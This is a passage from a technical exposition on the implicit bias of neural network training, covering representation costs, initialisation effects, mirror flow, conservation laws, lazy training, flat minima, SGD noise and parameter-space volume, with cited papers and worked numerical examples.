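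The functions with a cost of at most 1 therefore do not form a convex set, since the average of two of them can have a cost above 1. The penalty on functions is convex for one hidden layer but not in general for more, so with deeper networks a convex loss no longer guarantees that every local minimum in function space is global. The theorem does not cover networks with one output. It also leaves open whether some true norm agrees with the quasi-norm up to constant factors.

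Ongie and Parhi also show that, for N training examples, a deep network with N² neurons in each hidden layer is wide enough to reach the lowest penalised objective over all widths. In any network at least that wide, every optimal parameter setting computes an optimal function. With one hidden layer, N neurons were enough. For a thousand examples, the new bound is a million neurons in every hidden layer, far more than anyone uses for so little data.

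A function with finite cost at one depth also has finite cost at every greater depth. The pyramid function has infinite cost with one hidden layer but finite cost with two. Nobody knows whether a third hidden layer gives finite cost to any function that has infinite cost with two. For up to 11 inputs, networks with two hidden layers can compute every function made of finitely many linear pieces.

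### Does the quasi-norm explain why norms fail?

Ongie and Parhi suggest that their theorem justifies Razin and Cohen's finding that norms may not explain implicit bias. The connection is weak, because every norm and quasi-norm grows without limit during training in the matrix completion problem Razin and Cohen studied, so replacing a norm with a quasi-norm does not help explain the bias.

The failure also occurs with only two layers. The representation cost of a two-layer linear network is the nuclear norm, which is convex, so non-convexity can't be the cause.

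We can also compute what the deeper costs prefer in the same problem. The observed entries fix the determinant at −1, so the singular values are s and 1/s for some s ≥ 1. The cost is s^(2/L) + s^(−2/L), which is smallest at s = 1. This corresponds to an unobserved entry of t = 0 at every depth:

| t | Cost with 4 layers | Cost with 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.49 | 2.05 |
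| 100 | 10.10 | 2.22 |

Adding layers weakens the bias toward t = 0 but never reverses it. Gradient flow without a penalty, however, can send t to infinity. The exact rank, which is the limit of these costs, doesn't explain this either, because it is 2 for every t.

The argument also works without the divergence. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) replaces the observed zero with a small non-zero number, which keeps the lower bounds on the norms finite. For any given norm or quasi-norm, a small enough number still makes the final value larger than the minimum by any factor we choose.

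Ongie and Parhi describe the functions that explicit weight decay favours at its global minimum, where the quasi-norm is the exact cost. Razin and Cohen instead describe where gradient flow goes without a penalty.

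## When initialisation and the training path decide the function

A representation cost gives one number per function, so it cannot describe training in which two parameter settings of the same function lead to different results. This usually happens when training has no penalty. The loss is the same everywhere on a fibre, but its gradient with respect to the parameters varies, so the function that gradient descent learns can depend on where in the fibre it starts.

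### One starting function, three results

We return to the linear model f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, with βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ and one training example, input (1, 2) with target 5. Weight decay with a vanishing penalty selected β = (0, 2.5). Now there is no penalty, and training starts at v₁ = v₂ = 0 and u₁ = u₂ = √c, where c is positive. Every choice of c gives the zero function at the start, and rescaling turns any of these starting points into any other.

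Let gᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to βᵢ. By the chain rule, gradient flow changes the parameters at the rates

uᵢ′ = −gᵢvᵢ and vᵢ′ = −gᵢuᵢ.

The difference uᵢ² − vᵢ² then changes at the rate −2gᵢuᵢvᵢ + 2gᵢuᵢvᵢ = 0, so it keeps its initial value c throughout training. The coefficient βᵢ changes at the rate −(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)gᵢ. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², this is

βᵢ′ = −√(c² + 4βᵢ²) · gᵢ.

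The right side depends on the parameters only through the function and the constant c. If c is large, the square root stays close to c for both coefficients, so β follows ordinary gradient descent from zero, which leads to the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. If c is small, the square root is soon close to 2|βᵢ|, so the larger coefficient moves faster. The second coefficient has twice the gradient of the first, so it gets ahead, and its larger size then makes it grow faster still.

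| c | Initial u₁ and u₂ | Final (β₁, β₂) | Output at (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.66, 2.17) | −0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | (0.08, 2.46) | −2.30 |

All three runs fit the example exactly.

### Between squares and absolute values

We can describe these results as a penalty on functions. Dividing the equation for βᵢ by the square root and integrating from βᵢ = 0 shows that arcsinh(2βᵢ/c) is proportional to input i of the training example, with the same factor for both inputs. These two numbers are the derivatives of

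Q(β) = Σ [βᵢ·arcsinh(2βᵢ/c) − √(βᵢ² + c²/4) + c/2].

The gradient of Q at the final β is therefore perpendicular to the line of perfect fits. Q is convex, so the final β has the smallest Q of all perfect fits. Q is close to Σβᵢ²/c for large c and roughly log(1/c) times Σ|βᵢ| for small c.

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues derived this penalty in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (2020) for the model βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ², with every pᵢ and qᵢ starting at α. Apart from a constant factor, it is the Q above with c = 4α². As α shrinks, the bias moves from minimising the Euclidean norm to minimising the sum of absolute values. This matters most when only a few of many inputs are relevant. The fit with the smallest sum of absolute values then needs a number of examples proportional to the number of relevant inputs times the logarithm of the total number of inputs, while the fit with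 the smallest Euclidean norm needs a number proportional to the total.

Woodworth and colleagues prove that a moderately large α is enough to get close to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, but that α may have to be exponentially small to get close to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. If the training input in the example is (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 2), the sum of absolute values is smallest at β₁ = 0, but gradient flow ends at β₁ = 1.61 for c = 0.01 and at β₁ = 0.84 for c = 0.000001. To bring β₁ down to 0.01, c would have to be about 10⁻²⁸. The claim that small initialisation gives sparse functions therefore describes a limit, and real training may be far from it.

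More layers speed up the approach to this limit but do not change it. With D-th powers in place of squares and D at least 3, a polynomially small α is enough to get close to the sum of absolute values. Weight decay on the same network penalises Σ|βᵢ|^(2/D), which changes with depth. Suppose there are two training examples, input (1, −1, 0) with target 0 and input (2.5, 0, 1) with target 2.5. Both β = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 0, 2.5) fit them. For D = 4, gradient flow from a tiny start approaches (1, 1, 0), because its absolute values sum to 2 and those of (0, 0, 2.5) sum to 2.5. Weight decay selects (0, 0, 2.5), which has a penalty of √2.5 ≈ 1.58, compared with 2 for (1, 1, 0).

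Woodworth and colleagues show that gradient flow does not find the perfect fit nearest its starting point in parameter space, although it does in linear regression. In the example with c = 1, the nearest perfect fit is 1.55 from the start and computes β = (0.43, 2.28), but gradient flow stops 1.58 away, at β = (0.66, 2.17). It cannot reach the nearer point because it keeps u₂² − v₂² at 1, and at that point the difference is 1.84.

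The learned function depends on the balance between the initial weights as well as their overall size. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, studied a model that subtracts two copies of u·v with the same initial weights, so that it always computes zero before training. The bias depends on the initial value of u² + v². Initial weights of 0.1 and 0.1 have the same product as 1 and 0.01, but on the example with target 5 the first pair leads to β = (0.16, 2.42) and the second to β = (0.81, 2.09). In simulations with 100 examples and 1,000 inputs, five of them relevant, models with strongly unbalanced initial weights predicted badly even when the product of those weights was very small.

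### Mirror flow

The flow of β in the example is a mirror flow. For a strictly convex function R, mirror flow moves the gradient of R, instead of β itself, in the direction that lowers the loss:

(∇R(β))′ = −∇L(β).

With R(β) = ½‖β‖², this is ordinary gradient flow. In a linear model, the right side is always a combination of the training inputs. If training reaches a perfect fit, it is therefore the one that minimises

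R(β) − R(β₀) − ∇R(β₀)·(β − β₀),

where β₀ is the starting point. This expression is the Bregman divergence from β₀, and for R(β) = ½‖β‖² it is half the squared distance.

To find R, we compare how β moves under the two flows. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of β with respect to the parameters. Gradient flow on the parameters gives β′ = −JJᵀ∇L, and mirror flow gives β′ = −(∇²R)⁻¹∇L, where ∇²R is the matrix of second derivatives of R. These agree if JJᵀ is the inverse of ∇²R all along the path. For βᵢ = uᵢ² with positive uᵢ, JJᵀ is diagonal with entries 4βᵢ, so R is ¼Σβᵢ(log βᵢ − 1), a multiple of the negative entropy.

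Such an R does not always exist. JJᵀ may differ between two settings in the same fibre, and if gradient flow can reach both from the same start, no R can match both speeds. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, proved that such an R exists if the parametrisation commutes. Each coefficient βᵢ has its own direction of steepest increase in parameter space. In a commuting parametrisation, following the direction for β₁ for some time and then the one for β₂ leads to the same point as the reverse order. The products βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ satisfy this because different coefficients share no parameters. R depends on the parametrisation and the starting point but not on the loss. Conversely, every mirror flow is the gradient flow of some commuting parametrisation.

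Sharing a single weight can break the condition. For example, a linear neuron with two inputs computes f(x) = a(w·x), so β = aw. Increasing β₁ changes a and w₁, while increasing β₂ changes a and w₂. Because both moves change a, their order matters, and swapping two small moves leaves w slightly rotated. Gradient flow still keeps a² − ‖w‖² constant, so the current function and the initialisation together determine how fast β moves for a given gradient. If the neuron is balanced (a² = ‖w‖²), β moves twice as fast along its own direction as it does sideways for the same gradient. No convex R has second derivatives that match these speeds.

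Azulay and colleagues get around the problem by changing the clock. Speeding up or slowing down a flow changes when it reaches each point, but not which points it reaches. If we multiply the inverse of JJᵀ by √‖β‖, it becomes the matrix of second derivatives of ⅔‖β‖^(3/2). A balanced linear neuron that starts at β₀ and reaches a perfect fit therefore ends at the one that minimises

‖β‖^(3/2) − (3/2)·(β₀·β)/√‖β₀‖.

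In the example with target 5, starting at β₀ = (1, 0) leads to (2.31, 1.35), while ordinary linear regression from the same β₀ leads to (1.8, 1.6). Starting very close to zero leads to (1, 2).

The same method gives first-order conditions for a neuron with a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative totals by a small positive number instead of replacing them with zero. The method does not extend to ReLU itself, where Vardi and Shamir's theorem rules out a formula of this kind.

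### Conserved quantities

In these examples, a conserved quantity lets us write the equation for the function without the parameters. The function determines the fibre, the conserved quantity determines enough of the position within it, and together they determine the speed. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) defines a conservation law as a function of the parameters that stays constant under gradient flow for every data set. It shows that, when there are enough such laws, the flow of the parameters becomes a flow of the function alone, with a measure of distance that depends on the initialisation. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) calls such a flow an intrinsic dynamic.

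Rescaling illustrates how the laws arise. For a ReLU neuron whose incoming weights and bias form the vector w and whose outgoing weights form v, a small rescaling moves the parameters in the direction (w, −v). The loss does not change in that direction, so the loss gradient is perpendicular to (w, −v). This vector is also the gradient of ½(‖w‖² − ‖v‖²), so gradient flow keeps that quantity constant.

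Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, show that only some symmetries give conservation laws in gradient flow, whereas in physics Noether's theorem derives one from every continuous symmetry. In gradient flow, a law follows from a symmetry only if the direction in which the symmetry moves each point is the gradient of some function. Rotations fail this test because the function would have to increase all the way around a circle and still return to its starting value.

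Their example is the product UVᵀ of two 2 × 2 matrices. It has four independent continuous symmetries (three stretches and one rotation) but only three conservation laws, one for each distinct entry of UᵀU − VᵀV. In attention too, the stretches of the query and key matrices give conservation laws but the rotations do not. Nguyen and Montúfar prove that, near typical parameter settings, these laws and the corresponding ones for the value and output matrices are the only independent ones in an attention layer with several heads.

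Where a conservation law is missing, the starting point no longer determines the position within the fibre. The product of two invertible 2 × 2 matrices has four dimensions, but gradient flows from one starting point can spread over five dimensions of parameter space. Two training runs from the same starting point can therefore pass through the same function at different parameter settings, and may then continue at different speeds.

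Tao (2026), in *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, worked out how often this happens for products UVᵀ whose hidden dimension is larger than both the number of inputs and the number of outputs. For weights drawn from any continuous distribution, the probability that the start and the product determine the speed for every loss is zero, unless the product is a single number, in which case it is one. The exceptions include starts at which UᵀU − VᵀV is a multiple of the identity, after removing unused hidden dimensions. The product Z then changes at the rate

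Z′ = −√(σ²I + ZZᵀ)·G − G·√(σ²I + ZᵀZ),

where G is the gradient with respect to Z and σ is a constant. For a single number this is the speed in the first example, with σ = c/2. Theories that assume balanced weights therefore study a special case that random initialisation does not produce exactly. Tao's result concerns exact formulas that hold for every loss. A formula may still hold approximately, or exactly for one particular loss.

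### Hidden symmetries and finite steps

Some hidden symmetries of ReLU networks also give conservation laws. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that always-active neurons in the same layer conserve a matrix like the one for two linear layers, but only while the signs of their weights and biases keep them active.

The symmetry that moves an invisible fold gives no conservation law, not even a local one. In the earlier example with the second-layer neuron ReLU(2h₁ − 3h₂ − 1), raising the bias of h₁ by t and lowering the second-layer bias by 2t left the function unchanged. If the weight from h₁ to the second-layer neuron were fixed at 2, the bias of h₁ minus twice the second-layer bias would stay constant during training. But training also changes this weight, which changes the combination of biases that would have to stay constant.

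Conservation is exact only for infinitely small steps. In the first example, a gradient step of size η turns uᵢ² − vᵢ² into

(1 − η²gᵢ²)(uᵢ² − vᵢ²),

so small finite steps reduce the imbalance, and they do so fastest for the coefficient with the larger gradient. With c = 1, η = 0.05 and half the squared error as the loss, c falls to about 0.89 for the first coefficient and 0.60 for the second. Training ends at (0.73, 2.13) instead of (0.66, 2.17). So the step size affects the learned function as well, and here it moves the result away from the sparse solution even though both imbalances shrink.

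In *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut (2026) prove a general version for diagonal networks of any depth. Gradient descent with suitable finite steps, with or without random batches, still minimises a penalty like the one for gradient flow, but for a slightly different initialisation. This difference in initialisation depends on the whole training path and vanishes as the steps shrink.

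In larger models, the laws hold only roughly. Zhao and colleagues cite an observation that the imbalance decays exponentially at large learning rates. Nguyen and Montúfar tracked the attention laws in a language model during long training with a constant step size. The model could learn while approximately conserving these quantities, but conservation got worse over time for some groups of parameters.

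### Lazy training

When the first example starts with c = 100, the weights u₁ and u₂ change only from 10 to 10.0005 and 10.002, while v₁ and v₂ rise from 0 to 0.1 and 0.2. Because u is almost fixed, the output is nearly linear in v, and training is linear regression on v. This is called lazy training. The loss goes to zero while the parameters barely move relative to their size, so the network behaves like its linear approximation at initialisation. If gradient flow fits the data, it finds the fit that moves the parameters least. The bias can therefore again be described correctly in terms of parameters, and that description only needs translating into function space.

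A wide network can be lazy without large weights. Suppose that each βᵢ is a sum of products uv over k hidden neurons, with independent initial weights of standard deviation s. Positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the initial βᵢ is about s²√k in size. But its speed is the sum of the squared weights, about 2s²k. With 10,000 neurons and s = 0.1, βᵢ starts with a size near 1 and a speed near 200, and fitting targets of ordinary size hardly changes that speed. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that the size of the initial function, multiplied by √k, determines whether training is lazy. In their experiments with deep ReLU networks, standard initialisations were right at the edge of lazy training.

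### From least movement to least curvature

For a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input, we can work out what least movement means for the function. Suppose it has n neurons with incoming weights of 1 or −1, whose folds have density p(x). The initial outgoing weights are of order 1/√n. The gradient with respect to the incoming weights and biases is proportional to the outgoing weights and therefore small, so nearly all the change in the function comes from changes in the outgoing weights.

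Let g be the trained function minus the initial one. A short interval of length dx contains about n·p(x)·dx folds, and together they must change the slope of g by g″(x)·dx. Squares are cheapest when the neurons share the change equally, so each outgoing weight changes by g″(x)/(n·p(x)). Adding up the squares gives

(1/n) ∫ g″(x)²/p(x) dx.

Bending is penalised less where there are more initial folds, whereas the weight-decay penalty ∫|f″| weights bending equally at every location.

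Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, prove this for general initial distributions, with p(x) replaced by

ζ(x) = ∫ |w|³·P(w, −wx) dw,

where P is the joint density of a neuron's incoming weight and bias. On the part of the data range where ζ is positive, the trained network is within order 1/√n of the function that minimises ∫ g″²/ζ, with high probability. They illustrate this rate by training networks of increasing width.

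For normally distributed weights and biases with standard deviations σ_w and σ_b,

ζ(x) = 2σ_w³σ_b³ / (π(σ_b² + σ_w²x²)²).

If the weights and biases both have variance 1, the penalty for bending at x = 1 is four times the penalty at zero. If the variance of the biases is 0.1 instead, it is 121 times the penalty at zero. For uniformly distributed weights and biases, ζ is constant near zero. When the weights and biases have the same range, as in PyTorch's default setting, ζ is constant for inputs between −1 and 1, and beyond that the penalty grows with the fourth power of x.

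Where ζ is constant and the initial function is zero, the result is the natural cubic spline, the smooth curve through the data with the smallest ∫ f″². For the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) from the section on one hidden layer, it compares with the earlier fits as follows:

| Fit | Output at x = 1.5 | Total change in slope | Integral of f″² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fold at 1.5 | 0 | 2 | Infinite |
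| Smooth curve between 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| Natural cubic spline | 0.35 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Folds at 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2 | Infinite |

Weight decay on the weights alone ranks the spline below the other three functions, but lazy training selects it. A wide network approximates the spline with many tiny folds.

Stopping training early makes the result smoother because, after t steps, the function approximately minimises the sum of squared errors plus the curvature penalty divided by a multiple of t. With several input variables, the penalty still uses the Radon transform, but it squares the values and divides them by an initial density instead of taking absolute values. If that density is constant on a large enough region, the change in the function is a combination of the cubed distances ‖x − xⱼ‖³ to the training inputs, plus a linear term.

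### The linear part, and other measures of distance

Jin and Montúfar's theorem for one input has an awkward condition. It applies only after we subtract a particular linear function from the targets, and there is no practical way to compute that function. A skip connection avoids the problem. Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, remove the condition for incoming weights of 1 and −1. The change g then minimises the sum of three terms:

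- ∫ g″(x)²/p(x) dx, the curvature penalty, where p is the density of the initial biases;
- (g′(+∞) + g′(−∞))²;
- (∫ g″(x)|x| dx − 2g(0))²/E[b²], where E[b²] is the average squared initial bias.

The second term is the square of the term Savarese and colleagues found for weight decay without a skip connection. It equals 4a² for a straight line of slope a through the origin. The third term equals 4k²/E[b²] for a constant function k. Adding the same constant to every target can therefore change the shape of the learned function, and Liang and Montúfar show cases where the change is considerable. Several earlier papers had described lazily trained networks as cubic splines without accounting for this.

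Liang and Montúfar also train the parameters themselves by mirror flow, with a convex function φ applied to the change in each parameter. For a broad class of φ, the choice of φ makes no difference in the limit of infinite width. The parameters move so little that φ is approximately quadratic over the range of their changes, so only its second derivative at zero matters.

The choice matters if we multiply the changes by n before applying φ. Training is still lazy, but for networks that use the absolute value as their activation, the penalty becomes

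∫ D(g″(x)/p(x))·p(x) dx,

where D(z) = φ(z) − φ(0) − φ′(0)z. With φ(z) = z², this is the curvature penalty from before. Adding z⁴ to φ adds ∫ g″⁴/p³, which penalises sharp bends much more than gentle ones. The distribution of the initial parameters determines where bending is expensive, and φ determines how the expense grows with the size of the bend.

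## Flat minima, training noise and the number of settings per function

The biases discussed so far come from a penalty, a margin or a starting point. Three other explanations of what networks learn depend on the region around a parameter setting: how flat the loss is there, how random noise moves the parameters during training, and how much of parameter space computes the same function. Each starts as a statement about parameters and must be translated separately into a statement about functions.

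### Flatness and rescaling

A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Researchers argued in the 1990s that flat minima should generalise better because they take less information to describe. The usual measures of flatness come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace is the sum of the curvatures along a full set of mutually perpendicular directions.

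For the single neuron v·ReLU(wx) with target 6 at x = 1, the loss is (vw − 6)². At a perfect fit, the trace of the Hessian is 2(v² + w²). The trace is 74 at (v, w) = (6, 1), 24 at the balanced setting (√6, √6) and just above 720,000 at (600, 0.01), although all three settings compute the same function.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that the same happens in ReLU networks in general. If a minimum has a non-zero Hessian, rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue and the trace as large as we like. Two other definitions of flatness also fail:

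- The highest loss within a fixed distance of the minimum. Rescaling can make a layer's weights shorter than that distance. The neighbourhood then includes a setting where the whole layer is zero and the network's output is constant.
- The volume of the connected region where the loss stays almost as low as at the minimum. For the single neuron, the region with loss below 0.01 is a thin strip around the curve vw = 6. The part between w = 1 and w = 10 has an area of 0.46, and so does the part between 10 and 100, so the total is infinite. By this measure, every minimum with non-zero weights is equally flat.

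Dinh and colleagues found no such counterexample for the highest loss within a random subspace. They also object more generally that any invertible change of parameters keeps the same functions available but can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one. Researchers later designed measures to correct for rescaling, but *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling individual neurons can still change these measures.

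One remedy is to take the minimum trace over the fibre, as with the norm. For a slope of a, this minimum is 4|a|, twice the representation cost. In this model, the flattest setting is also the one with the smallest weights.

### What the step size rules out

The step size of gradient descent also limits the curvature of the minima where it can settle. In a direction with curvature h, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, which brings the parameters closer only if h is below 2/η. With η = 0.05 the limit is 40, so gradient descent can settle at (√6, √6) but not at (6, 1). Every setting in the fibre of slope a has a curvature of at least 4|a|, so gradient descent cannot settle at any setting with a slope above 10.

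Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, derived such a bound for networks with one hidden layer and one input. Let the loss be half the mean squared error. At a perfect fit, the largest curvature is at least the squared length of the average gradient of the output over the training inputs. The output bias contributes 1 to this squared length. A neuron with incoming weight w, outgoing weight v and a fold at t contributes

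w²A² + v²B² ≥ 2|vw|AB.

For a right-facing neuron, A is the average of ReLU(x − t) over all the training inputs, and B is p√(1 + m²), where p is the share of inputs to the right of t and m is their mean. The product |vw| is the slope change c at the fold, so rescaling drops out. If g(t) is the smaller value of AB for the two directions the neuron can face, then gradient descent can settle only at functions with

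Σ |c|·g(t) ≤ 1/η − ½.

This is a weighted version of the curvature cost ∫|f″|. Suppose the inputs are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and η = 0.5. The weight g is 0.354 at t = 0 and 0.056 at t = 1, so the slope can change by at most 4.2 at t = 0 and 26.6 at t = 1. Beyond the outermost inputs, g is zero, so the bound does not limit how much the slope can change.

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to noisy targets and to minima that do not fit them exactly. For networks with one input variable, the prediction error at these minima shrinks at a nearly optimal rate as the number of training examples grows, except near the edges of the data.

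With several input variables, stability guarantees much less. Take n different input vectors of length 1 with arbitrary labels between −1 and 1. Each vector lies on the surface of the unit ball, so a hyperplane can separate it from all the others, and one neuron can fit its label alone. If we build a network without an output bias from n such neurons and rescale each one to be as flat as possible, the largest curvature is at most 2√2/n. For a thousand random labels, the curvature is below 0.003, and gradient descent would be stable at any step size up to about 700. But the norm is large, because the folds have to lie close to the surface. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) proves that neurons that are rarely active but have large weights make the guarantees from stability exponentially weaker as the number of input variables grows. Guarantees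 based on a bound on the norm do not weaken in this way.

### How gradient noise moves parameters along a fibre

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Like the full gradient, each batch gradient is perpendicular to the fibre, so only the finite size of the steps changes the quantities that gradient flow would conserve. As in the previous section, each step multiplies the single neuron's imbalance, v² − w², by 1 − η²g², where g is now the derivative of the batch loss with respect to the slope. Without noise, g goes to zero as training approaches a perfect fit, so some imbalance can remain. With noisy labels, g keeps fluctuating and the imbalance keeps shrinking. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with the function held fixed,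 the average squared imbalance goes to zero if η² times the average of g⁴ is less than twice the average of g².

This drift is slow. If the label noise has variance 1 and η = 0.001, training from (6, 1) takes roughly 170,000 steps to halve the imbalance, whereas the slope adapts to a new target within about a hundred steps. The drift leads to the balanced setting, which weight decay would also select.

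To find out which functions this favours, Aladrah and colleagues assume that the function always changes much faster than the imbalance. They then measure how much of the parameter space near perfect balance belongs to each slope a, and find a density proportional to 1/|a|, so slope 1 gets six times the weight of slope 6. This factor depends on the definition of "near". They allow the same range of v² − w² at every slope, which makes the band narrower where the weights are larger. A band of constant width would give a density proportional to 1/√|a| and a factor of 2.4. They also use the method in reverse to design a parametrisation that favours weights of −1 and 1.

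### Factorisations of the identity

In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) examine which parameter setting SGD selects among those that compute the same function. Their network has two linear layers, I + W₁ and I + W₂, where I is the identity matrix. It is trained to copy its input, using examples with noisy labels. Setting W₁ and W₂ to zero solves the task, as does any invertible first layer followed by its inverse.

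They approximate SGD by gradient flow on the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. Only the second term varies among perfect solutions. In one dimension, with layers a and 1/a, this term is proportional to a² + 1/a², which is smallest at a = 1 and a = −1. In their experiments, SGD first reached the curve of perfect solutions and then drifted along it to one of these two points.

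With more dimensions, the first layer becomes orthogonal if all outputs have equally noisy labels. Otherwise its singular values are proportional to the fourth roots of the noise variances. An output with 16 times the noise variance of another gets twice the stretch in the first layer, and the second layer undoes it. Trained 16-dimensional networks closely matched this prediction. Weight decay moved the singular values towards 1, but with unequal noise it did not bring W₁ and W₂ to zero.

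So gradient noise does not always lead to the setting with the smallest norm, or to the flattest one. Arditi and colleagues cite an analysis in which equal label noise selects the flattest solution but unequal noise can select a sharper one.

The outcome also depends on the parametrisation. When W₁ and W₂ were each written as a product of two trainable matrices, both collapsed to zero even without weight decay. With all the factors at zero, every batch gradient is zero, so noise no longer moves the weights. Residual networks with ReLU blocks showed a similar collapse. It is still unclear when the approximation works. Its predictions were less accurate when the input and noise covariances did not share the same principal axes.

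### The share of parameter space per function

The third explanation is based on how many parameter settings produce each function. If we draw the parameters at random, the probability of a function is the share of the distribution that lies in its fibre. With continuous outputs, this probability is usually zero for any single function. Experiments therefore use yes-or-no outputs on a finite list of inputs, and treat two settings as producing the same function if they give the same answers on that list.

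Even in the simplest network, some functions have a much larger share of the parameter settings than others. Suppose a single neuron takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes if their weighted sum is positive. It outputs no for all 128 input combinations if none of its weights is positive, which has probability 1/128 for weights drawn symmetrically around zero. There are 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no functions of seven such inputs, so choosing one uniformly would give the always-no function a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

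Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis measured this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), for a network with the same seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. They sampled up to 10¹⁰ parameter settings and counted how often each function appeared. The frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed and closely followed a law in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(88.7·r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. If the law is extrapolated to all functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

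All the frequent functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, meaning their lists of answers are easy to compress. A general result from information theory predicts this pattern. It states that the probability of an output is at most 2^(−aK + b), where K approximates the length of the output's shortest description and a and b are constants. If a network's functions have unequal shares of the parameter settings, the result implies that the common functions must be simple, but it does not prove that the shares are unequal.

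Even if each simple function has a high probability, most random networks may compute complex ones, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Under the fitted law, the million most common functions together account for only about 16% of the draws, and half of the draws give functions outside the 10¹⁹ most common.

If we keep only the random settings that fit the training data, each remaining function's probability is its original share of the settings divided by the total share of all functions that fit. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared this Bayesian probability with the results of training. In each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starting points, stopped each as soon as it classified all the training examples correctly, and recorded its answers on a test set. They estimated the Bayesian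 probabilities with a formula for infinitely wide networks.

The probabilities of functions that fit the training data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. For the functions that training found, the two probabilities agreed well across fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and several optimisers. The tasks were yes-or-no classifications of data such as MNIST images and film reviews. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the main source of the bias is the way parameters map to functions. The choice of optimiser had a smaller but measurable effect.

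### How far the volume argument reaches

The shares depend on the distribution we draw the parameters from. For the ReLU network with seven inputs, choosing among several normal and uniform distributions made little difference. But *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) reports that in deep tanh networks with a large enough weight variance, the preference for simple functions starts to disappear as depth grows. A simplicity bias is therefore not automatic, though people rarely use such settings.

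The agreement with SGD may also come partly from the wide networks in these experiments. In linear regression, the agreement is exact. Gradient descent takes a random starting point to the nearest perfect fit. If the starting points follow a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions, the end points have the same distribution as parameters drawn at random and kept only if they fit perfectly. Lazy training of a network's output layer is also linear regression, so we should expect agreement there too. The networks of Mingard and colleagues were wide enough for the infinite-width formula to work well. When training is not lazy, starting points that compute the same function can lead to different results, as in the example with one starting function, and each function's share of parameter settings is not enough to predict which result training will reach.

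### Fibres of infinite volume

Rescaling gives most fibres infinite volume, so their shares are only defined if the distribution limits the weights. Portilheiro, Liebana and colleagues (2026), in *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries*, ask what happens as this limit disappears. They study Langevin dynamics, which is gradient flow with added noise of equal strength in every direction. With weight decay, the parameters eventually follow the density

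exp(−(loss + ½λ‖θ‖²)/T),

where the temperature T measures the strength of the noise.

If T goes to zero first and then λ, only the setting with the smallest penalty in each fibre matters, and the result is the representation cost. If λ goes to zero at a fixed temperature, the size of the fibres matters instead. For the product a = vw, every fibre grows at the same rate, in proportion to log(T/λ). Leaving the loss aside, slope 1 has 1.34 times the weight of slope 6 at λ/T = 0.001 and 1.15 times at one millionth. The ratio tends to 1 as λ goes to zero, so the preference for small slopes disappears.

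For products of square matrices, a preference remains. For a 2 × 2 product W, the limiting weight is the average of 1/‖Wq‖ over all directions q. The identity has weight 1. A matrix with singular values 1.4 and 0.2 has the same sum of squared singular values but has weight 1.52, so the noise favours matrices that are close to low rank.

In ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, or with hidden biases, a fixed share of all directions in parameter space gives a dead network that outputs zero everywhere. As weight decay weakens, the noise pushes the weights outwards, and in most other directions the outputs and the loss become very large. Portilheiro and colleagues prove that the probability of the zero function then tends to 1 if the loss grows without bound whenever a non-zero function is scaled up. They call this "heat death". In simulations without weight decay, networks with three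 hidden layers increasingly ended up outputting zero on both training inputs, even though this raised the loss.

Unlike this model, ordinary SGD has noise that is stronger in some directions than in others and tends to balance the weights within a fibre. But the theorem shows that when the weights are unbounded, the total volume of a fibre cannot explain why ReLU networks learn useful functions.

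### Effective width collapse

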